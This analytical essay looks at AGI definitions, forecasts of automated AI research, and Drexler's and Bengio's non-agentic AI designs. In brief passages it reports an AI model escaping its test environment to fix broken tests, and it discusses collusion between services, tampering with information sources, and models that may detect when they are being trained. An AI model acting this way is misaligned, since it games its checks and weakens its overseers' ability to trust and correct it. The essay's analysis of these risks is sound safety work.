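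The claim that AGI already exists is easy to defend under a loose definition. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas says that we got AGI "when we started to have language". He argues that predicting text is a special kind of narrow task, because a model must learn a great deal about the world to do it well, and people can then ask it almost anything. By this standard Astra is an AGI, but so were much weaker models in 2023. Forrester sets a somewhat higher bar, with four stages, and concludes that Astra just about passes the first. A system at that stage works within one field under close supervision, so it is odd to call it general.

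Astra has a weaker case for being AGI under stricter definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most jobs. 吴 reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the AutomationBench result is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition. Todd made a similar objection about earlier models in April, in *Do we already have AGI?*. He argued that if AGI means an AI you would rather hire than a person for almost any job, a model with uneven abilities doesn't qualify, even if some of those abilities are superhuman.

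Huxiu reports a practical example of such unevenness, in which an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

The best evidence that Astra is general is its result on ARC-AGI-3. Forrester puts earlier leading models' scores at about 1%. Astra wrote its own software libraries during play to deal with unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize also found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. This is much closer to learning a new task than to recalling an old one. But ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and games give quick and definite feedback. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Astra's efficiency within a game does not answer this objection,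 because the count of actions leaves out everything the model learned beforehand.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that language models are more general than earlier systems but far less general than people. Even after training on the public web, they struggle to imitate some writing styles or to use simple websites reliably. They also need much more material than people do to learn such skills. To teach a model about a niche in healthcare, developers may have to find or generate large amounts of data, clean it and rewrite parts of it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in.

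Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that models have become much better at using computers, but it does not measure how much practice that took. Ng's account would therefore be compatible with even higher scores, because he expects piecemeal work and limited generalisation to keep producing rapid progress. Epoch AI adds that in a contingent world this progress lasts only as long as developers can keep paying for it.

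## Automating AI research: what generality means for timelines

So far, people have planned most of the piecemeal work that Ng describes. If an AI system could do that work by itself, the gaps in today's models would matter much less. A system good at AI research but poor at chemistry or office work might still design a successor that was good at everything. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each new system helps build the next.

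AI research therefore matters more for timelines than any other science. It also looks easier to automate than most, since it happens mainly on computers and many of its results are numbers that a program can check. People disagree about whether that makes it narrow enough to automate by itself.

### The route in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of this route is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models to be especially good at AI research so that it can outpace its rivals.

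The scenario splits AI research into two skills. Research engineering means designing experiments and writing the code for them. Research taste means deciding what to study and which experiments to run. Taste is harder to train because it takes longer to find out whether a decision was good and there is less data to learn from.

1. In early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 speeds up progress in algorithms by 50%, so the company does a week and a half's worth of research each week.
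2. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good an engineer as the top human experts, but its taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI.
3. In March, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but progress is only four times as fast.
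4. OpenBrain uses this workforce to build training environments for Agent-3's weak skills, including taste and large-scale coordination.
5. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and progress is 50 times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments prevents a larger gain.
6. In December, the company has a superintelligence that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

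Generality grows mainly in the fourth step, when AI takes over finding and fixing its own weaknesses. But the route starts from a system that is already broad, though uneven, much like today's language models. Agent-1 has expert knowledge of every academic field but is weak at long tasks, such as beating video games it has never played. The route therefore gives no reason to think that a narrow system, such as AlphaZero, could build a general one.

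Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, explains the appeal of this order in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Research inside a data centre avoids most of the obstacles that automation faces in the physical world, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Superintelligence could therefore arrive in a world that had otherwise changed little. Even commercial AI products might be unimpressive, because companies would rather use their computing power for research than for releasing new models.

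### From AI research to general ability

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, also published the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model expresses this story mathematically, with separate milestones for AI research and general ability.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all of the company's AI research, which makes its human researchers obsolete |
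| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

What happens after the second milestone depends mostly on whether the AI systems' taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months. If taste improves quickly enough for each doubling to take half as long as the one before, four doublings take 22.5 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 24 months. If ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, so that each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, four doublings take more than eight years.

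Even Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought the fast version was less likely than not. In December 2025, he put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

For the question of generality, the weakest part of the AI Futures Project's model is the step from AI research to other fields. The project mainly models research on algorithms, and it calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough". A system could be very good at improving training methods and still lack the data or feedback needed to train an AI that is good at chemistry.

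The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their dates several times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that when the scenario came out, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not was later. The table gives those later dates, with AGI defined as the third milestone above.

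| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model gave less credit to partly automated research |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | AI had improved at programming faster than expected |

The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which made both medians about a year and a half earlier. None of its main reasons for the change was evidence about breadth. The forecasters moved their dates for a general system because they had changed their minds about programming, and that only makes sense if automated programming leads fairly reliably to general ability.

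### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject that assumption in their 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that research requires more than abstract reasoning. To replace a researcher, an AI system would also have to operate ordinary software, work with other people, interpret images and instruments, and keep a complicated project coherent for months. A system that could do all this could also do most other jobs, so companies would have automated much of the economy before they could fully automate research.

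Their main example is the job of a medical scientist. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks taken from a US government-sponsored survey of occupations, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified, and the others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and many of those tasks needed physical presence or complex computer use.

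This fits Bensinger's forecast that automating a whole science will require a general reasoner, although Erdil and Barnett expect a much more gradual transition than he does. If they are right, automating AI research is not a shortcut to AGI, because a system that could do all of it would already be very general.

The argument works well for medicine but less well for AI research, which doesn't require physical lab work such as preparing tissue samples. Critics have also pointed out that AI researchers are expensive, and that their employers understand the work, have detailed records of it for training, and face few rules about who may do it. Failures also matter less in research than in many ordinary jobs. A model that produces one brilliant idea and nine useless ones could be valuable in a laboratory long before anyone would trust it to perform surgery.

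Erdil and Barnett also expect most of AI's economic gains to come from automating ordinary work. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity after 1988. Critics reply that a country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons first could gain a decisive lead in power, even if automating shops and offices would have added more to its income.

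Events since 2025 have supported the critics' view of programming. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, while Astra still fails at many routine office tasks. But programming is only part of a researcher's job, and the rest may need the broader abilities that Erdil and Barnett describe.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one month now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* months, so the whole speeds up by

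speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, for example, the remaining 10% takes up 92% of the total time. Making the AI even faster would save very little time, so the company would gain more by automating the remaining tasks. The existing system does those tasks badly, which is a reason to want broader systems.

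The formula assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another, so that no amount of extra programming makes up for a slow experiment. This is too strict. With unlimited programmers, a laboratory could analyse each experiment more thoroughly or choose projects that need fewer of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, and use a more general formula:

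speed-up = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Amdahl's law is the case where *σ* = 0.5. In the next table, research labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight (*f* = 0.5), and only the labour speeds up.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
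| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett point out that if the value were similar in AI research, a self-improvement loop that relied on software alone would stop after less than a tenfold gain. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself, but they note that computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress needs experiments as well as ideas.

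*AI 2027* includes some of these limits, since its enormous workforce of coders speeds up progress only fourfold. But the scenario also treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable sources of progress, each normally supplying about half. In June 2027, algorithms improve at ten times the usual rate while computing power grows at its usual rate, so overall progress speeds up by (10 + 1)/2, or roughly the scenario's factor of five (bottom row of the table). Under Amdahl's law, the same tenfold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.8.

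Lifland suggests that companies with a vast amount of AI labour could partly get around the shortage of computing power by moving to research that depends less on large experiments. Erdil and Barnett would reply that earlier tools, including software libraries and the first AI coding assistants, also automated much of the programming in research without causing a dramatic acceleration. That argument was stronger in 2025, before AI could take on whole programming projects.

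### What happened at Anthropic and Epoch AI

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September and that daily code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's October 2026 article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

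The effect on research is probably less dramatic than these figures sound. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect is probably larger, because people also use Claude in the work they lead. The amount of code is also a poor measure, since an engineer with an AI assistant may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

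Estimates of the time saved vary widely. In its August 2026 forecast, AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their programming 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The first survey covered only heavy users of Claude's programming tool, and staff may well exaggerate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in its study.

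Kokotajlo settled on a speed-up of 2 in August and assumed that the gain above 1 would double every five months. On that trend, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, so programming would be 20 times as fast by about May 2028. He took this as the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

METR's next estimate changed the forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. That would mean AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that real-world progress was at only about 65% of the scenario's pace.

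Under Amdahl's law, a 45-fold speed-up on 42% of the work would produce a 1.7-fold speed-up overall, so Anthropic's figures for code and METR's estimate for progress can both be right. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the lower end AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. A range this wide is a weak basis for a confident forecast, although even the lower end would be a real acceleration.

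Models did less well when Epoch AI tested six of them on its own work in November. None met its standard for employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the hand-graded results that Hong reported, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

Models failed at research tasks mostly because they lacked taste. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is especially serious for recursive self-improvement, because a system that cannot recognise better work than its own will also struggle to judge whether its successor is an improvement.

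Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Both findings could be right if models choose experiments well when they can soon measure whether they were right, and badly when the value of a result is a matter of judgement. AI research involves many choices of both kinds.

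### Rapid progress without general superintelligence

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this difference to last. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large systems of AI chips within a few years. He also finds it reasonable to expect companies to automate research on model architecture and training data selection in two to three years, at least for the current type of model. But he thinks this will make experiments easier without making the resulting models very different in nature.

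His reason is that much of the engineering has a clear score. An agent trying to speed up training can measure how many tokens each chip processes per second, and one trying to make a model cheaper to run can measure the cost per answer. AI can improve these numbers the way AlphaEvolve improved its programs. The gains would make AI much cheaper and spread it through the economy, even if models never became superhuman at anything economically valuable outside mathematics and programming.

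In other sciences, Lambert expects many discoveries that connect separate fields, because models can read far more papers than any specialist. He leaves open whether this will transform science or only speed up the progress scientists were already making.

Lambert's view fits most of the evidence from 2026, including Anthropic's code figures and the weak taste AI showed in Epoch's test. It is less clear why automated research on architectures would keep producing the same type of model. Cheap experiments let researchers test more unusual ideas, one of which might supply a missing ability such as lasting learning. Lambert himself expects good ideas to become more valuable once code is easy to write. His forecast therefore depends on AI being much worse at having good ideas than at carrying them out, and on people not finding them quickly with AI's help.

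### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from June, considers what could happen after AGI. Its co-authors include Legg and Hutter, who devised the measure of universal intelligence. The paper describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and discusses four routes to such a system, all of which could operate at the same time.

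| Route | What would have to happen | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, data and larger models | Whether more of the same produces new abilities |
| New methods | Researchers find something better than today's large networks and training | Nobody can predict such breakthroughs |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work and achieve more together than any could alone | How such groups behave, and whether copies of one model gain much from working together |
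| Recursive improvement | AI systems do the research that produces better ones | Whether the gains grow, level off or fade |

For the first route, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. They leave open whether investment can keep growing so fast. They calculate that even if it cannot, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year.

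Recursive improvement can take three forms. AI systems can improve the designs of their successors, produce data and tools from which later systems learn, or specialise and use the resources they save to expand. AlphaZero used the second form for each game it learned, since its design stayed fixed while data from its practice games improved the network. Recursive improvement therefore does not necessarily produce generality, because a system can improve enormously at the task it is scored on and remain limited to that task.

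Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving a general system, developers need a measure of general ability that is fast, detailed and still reliable when the system is better than the people who check it, and nobody has one. Without it, self-improvement might continue in mathematics and programming but stall elsewhere, which is close to what Lambert expects. The paper suggests that AI could help build the tests, but a model that rates its own output above better work would make them unreliable.

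The paper also describes a possible "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, speeding up research within existing concepts would not be enough to produce a new science. The paper does not claim that this or any other barrier will stop progress, and it leaves open how large each one is.

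All four routes begin with human-level AGI, so the paper does not show that a narrower system could start the process. But it says that less capable systems may speed up the research needed to reach AGI, and that weak forms of recursive improvement are probably under way. It also reports a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need additions, such as lasting learning, to reach AGI.

### Current forecasts

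The forecasts below use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What it assumes about generality |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress | AI can take over AI research before it matches experts everywhere |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 | Programming and research taste improve together as one skill |
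| Lambert, October 2026 | Automated research on architecture and data for current models in two to three years, but no general superintelligence | Gains in checkable engineering do not carry over to everything else |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation: median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 | The milestone itself requires breadth, whatever route leads to it |

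METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is partly a response to the AI Futures Project's earlier model. That model relied on the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, and METR found that changing one uncertain assumption about this trend could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model avoids this problem, but it cannot predict how soon superintelligence would follow because it does not separate research taste from programming. It also came out nine months before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

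The Forecasting Research Institute's dates, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are much later partly because the milestone requires AI to surpass professionals in every occupation. If AI did so in all but one occupation by 2032, and in the last one in 2050, the milestone would arrive in 2050. The dates also assume that AI reaches the milestone this century. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, so some members might now give earlier dates.

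Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still doubt that AI will outdo good professionals in every occupation before the 2040s, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 isn't simply a disagreement. But holding both views would require expecting a long delay between the two, and *AI 2027* puts superintelligence only four months after the first superhuman AI researcher. As with the LessWrong forecasts of 2023, much depends on how hard it is to add what current models lack, but people now also disagree about whether AI will do most of that work.

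Some forecasters already distinguish automated coding from the broader milestone of expert-level AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts close to Lifland's, but expected automated coding somewhat sooner and expert-level AI somewhat later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds a similar difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Erdil and Barnett co-founded. The two sides can expect the same benchmark scores but different timelines because they disagree about how well those scores track progress towards human-level AI.

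Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 was among the boldest. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly refute it by mid-2027, but allowed that AI might make research engineering about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic already suggests a larger effect, since doubling the speed of engineering alone would less than double the speed of research overall.

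The coming year should provide a fairly direct test of Erdil and Barnett's argument. If a company can replace its AI researchers in 2027 while its models still fail at ordinary office work, AI research was narrow enough to automate early. If the same models can also do most office jobs, Erdil and Barnett were right that research needs breadth, even if they were wrong about how long automation would take.

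## Two designs for science without a general agent

Most companies that try to automate AI research use general agents. But developers might be able to get the breadth that science needs without putting it in a single agent. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed spreading that breadth across many services with limited tasks. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one system with very broad knowledge and no goals of its own. Microsoft's more recent plan for a bounded superintelligence has a similar aim.

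### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from how people develop AI, rather than from the self-improving rational agent that earlier writers on superintelligence had usually imagined. Research teams build systems that perform tasks, and building those systems is itself a set of tasks that AI can take over. AI could therefore speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself.

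In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a service does a task for a user, such as translating a document. The collection of services becomes general because some of them develop new ones. Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value", since the collection could in principle do anything they could.

Part of the argument is that learning and doing can be separate. People learn as they work, but a developer can train an AI system, stop the training and release a fixed copy. A system with broad knowledge can also have a narrow task. A translation system benefits from knowing about medicine and law, but its job ends when it has produced the translation.

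Drexler therefore accepts that science may need breadth, and denies only that a single agent must have it. By most definitions, the whole collection of AI services would be a superintelligence.

### How the services would take up a new problem

Suppose a fungus is destroying wheat and existing fungicides have stopped working. The example is invented, but the types of service come from Drexler's report.

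1. A planning service suggests several approaches, with the likely costs, benefits and risks of each. A person chooses to look for a new fungicide.
2. Another service divides the project into tasks and finds a service for each. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that a program can look up the closest match.
3. No existing service can predict whether a molecule will get through this fungus's cell wall. A development service gathers data, trains a model for the job, tests it and releases a fixed copy.
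4. Some services propose molecules and others look for flaws. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to collude with the designers.
5. People or robots test the best candidates, and the development service uses the results to improve the model.
6. The services stop when the task is finished or the budget runs out.

In the search for halicin, people did the equivalent of the first three steps. In Drexler's design, AI services do most of that work and can build a model for any scientific task, so they must have much of the general ability that Bensinger argues is needed. Drexler relies mainly on limited goals for safety. Each service has a deadline, a budget and a defined scope, and its training penalises wasted resources and side effects. A system with such a goal would have no reason to spend effort gaining power over the next decade.

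The fifth step is probably the hardest for this design. If every candidate fails, the fault might be in the cell-wall model, the choice of molecules or the original plan, and no specialist covers all three. A coordinating service could, but it would have to track the whole project for months and revise the plan along the way, which is much of what a general agent does.

Drexler doesn't claim that CAIS would be safe regardless of who uses it. The services could help people build dangerous agents, and he says that how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services needs further study.

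### What language models changed

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4's release. He thought the overall picture had held up well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many jobs with prompts and some extra training. The Virtual Lab later worked this way.

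He also thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. General agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. He warned that someone could prompt a language model to play the part of an agent with almost any goal, including world conquest.

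The change makes containment harder. A narrow translation system cannot design a virus, whatever its user asks, but a general model prompted to translate may well be able to, so its developers have to rely on training it to refuse and restricting what it can access. Short tasks and independent critics may still help, but CAIS loses much of the protection that truly narrow systems would give.

### Whether separate services can compete

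In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called the ideas in Drexler's report important but doubted many of its conclusions. He agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far they might merge into something like one agent with goals. If they did, CAIS might describe the first stage of AI development well but the most dangerous stage badly. Rohin Shah, who summarized the report, also thought unified agents seemed to work better.

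One reason separate services might perform worse than a single system is that information gets lost between them. A service that summarises papers may leave out an odd remark that would have explained a failed experiment. A single system trained on the whole job can learn which details matter, because training rewards the final result. It can also use what it learns on one task to do better on others.

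Drexler replies that training a system on a whole job is compatible with CAIS, as long as the job has limits. AlphaFold 2 supports him, since its parts were trained together and the resulting system was still narrow. The reply is less convincing for a job as open-ended as running a biology laboratory, because its limits are much harder to set in advance.

A commenter on Shah's summary argued that, however good the services were, people would have a compelling reason to build a powerful agent if the first to do so could seize power before anyone else was ready. Drexler expects such agents to appear in a world that already has superintelligent services, which could help defend against them. But capable general agents have arrived well before any such collection of services.

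### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes a single system with broad abilities, designed to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Bengio and his colleagues think that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system has limited intelligence, whereas their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

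The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A theory's probability is proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × *P*(data | theory)

so the system favours short theories that fit the data. To answer a question, it averages over the theories:

*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

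Suppose only two theories could explain how a new drug works.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| Weight for simplicity, relative to A | 1 | 1/4 |
| Probability of the data if the theory is true | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the theory, given the data | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the drug is toxic if the theory is true | 1% | 40% |

The system would put the chance of toxicity at 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 14%. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 1%, which could be a disastrous mistake.

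Unlike a language model, Scientist AI would also treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that explaining human writing instead of imitating it will stop the system from picking up human drives such as self-preservation.

Real problems have far too many possible theories to list, so neural networks would have to approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large network. A good set of theories might likewise be compact enough to learn from modest data, and could then generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine. But in biology, unlike in Go, most of the work is finding the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on fairly short theories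 in particular fields.

### Choosing experiments without a goal

Scientists also have to decide what to test. Scientist AI would favour experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories. Uncertainty is measured in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The two theories above have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so *H* is about 0.92 bits. Three possible experiments would reduce it by very different amounts.

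| Experiment | Chance of a positive result under A | Chance under B | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 0.48 bits |

The third experiment is the best choice because the theories' predictions of its result differ most. The system can work this out without any preference about which theory is true, and people can then decide whether to run the experiment.

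However, the formula doesn't measure how important a question is. An experiment on a trivial question might yield more bits than a small step towards a cancer drug. Applying the formula to one experiment at a time also undervalues preparatory work. Building a better microscope gives no information about either theory, though every later experiment may depend on it. To recognise the microscope's value, the system would have to plan several steps towards a distant result, which is much closer to having a goal.

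A system that valued information might tamper with the source of that information. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose having the system consider an imaginary world in which its computations cannot affect the experiment. They leave the larger purpose of the research to people, which is reasonable but means that Scientist AI would not fully automate a science in Bensinger's sense.

### What LawZero has built

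Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop this approach. LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

The most detailed version of the design is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

| Part | What it does |
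|---|---|
| Predictor | Estimates the probability that a statement is true |
| Explainer | Suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess |
| Scaffold | Code that people can inspect, which sends queries to the Predictor, may use other tools and decides what to release |
| Guardrail | Withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much |

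The central rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. If a forecast leads to a good outcome, that outcome can become evidence for a later version to explain, but not a reward.

The safety argument is that serious harm would usually take many coordinated mistakes. Few possible Predictors would make them, and training has no reason to seek out those few. The paper proves that, under its assumptions,

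*P*(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million, but if *C* were a billion, the formula would guarantee nothing. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the argument depends on informal reasons for thinking both are small.

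In one of the paper's examples, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for a particular large-scale harm to occur. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. Mistakes often share a cause. If one false belief about psychology produced all 10,000, and the system had a 1% chance of holding it, the chance of the harm would also be 1%.

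Much of the system is still missing. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but has no finished algorithm for it. Its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction.

LawZero has also found in experiments that existing language models could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This suggests that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained, which would make its behaviour in training a less reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. The experiments give a reason to look for a different kind of AI, but they don't show that Scientist AI would work.

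### Why agents might outcompete tools

In this debate, a tool AI only provides information and leaves the actions to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. Agents don't have to wait for people, and they can get better results by choosing what to compute, learn from and test.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs only ten tests. A system that receives results in random order needs about 680 tests on average to find the exact dose, even if it interprets the data equally well.

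But choosing a dose is a very limited kind of action. A commenter who worked in high-frequency trading pointed out that systems can fall anywhere between only giving advice and being fully autonomous. Trading programs, for example, act by themselves under tight restrictions. Another critic argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed dataset, which involves no action. Branwen's argument is therefore strong evidence that useful systems will make choices, but weaker evidence that they need broad, long-term goals.

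Tools may also be easy to turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal. The tool is one of the user's most valuable resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail, but say that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

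Training could also unintentionally make a tool more agent-like. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as they learn to solve harder problems, citing OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This problem is more serious for CAIS, which allows reinforcement learning, than for Scientist AI, whose training excludes rewards for real-world results.

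Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a system without agency would lose to its competitors. They say the Scaffold can search databases and run programs while the Predictor stays free of goals. They thus accept that a useful system has to act, but they want it to act through code that people can read. It is unclear whether such code can compete with a network trained to carry out long projects, because programmers would have to write down research strategies that an agent could learn by practice.

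### The record since 2023

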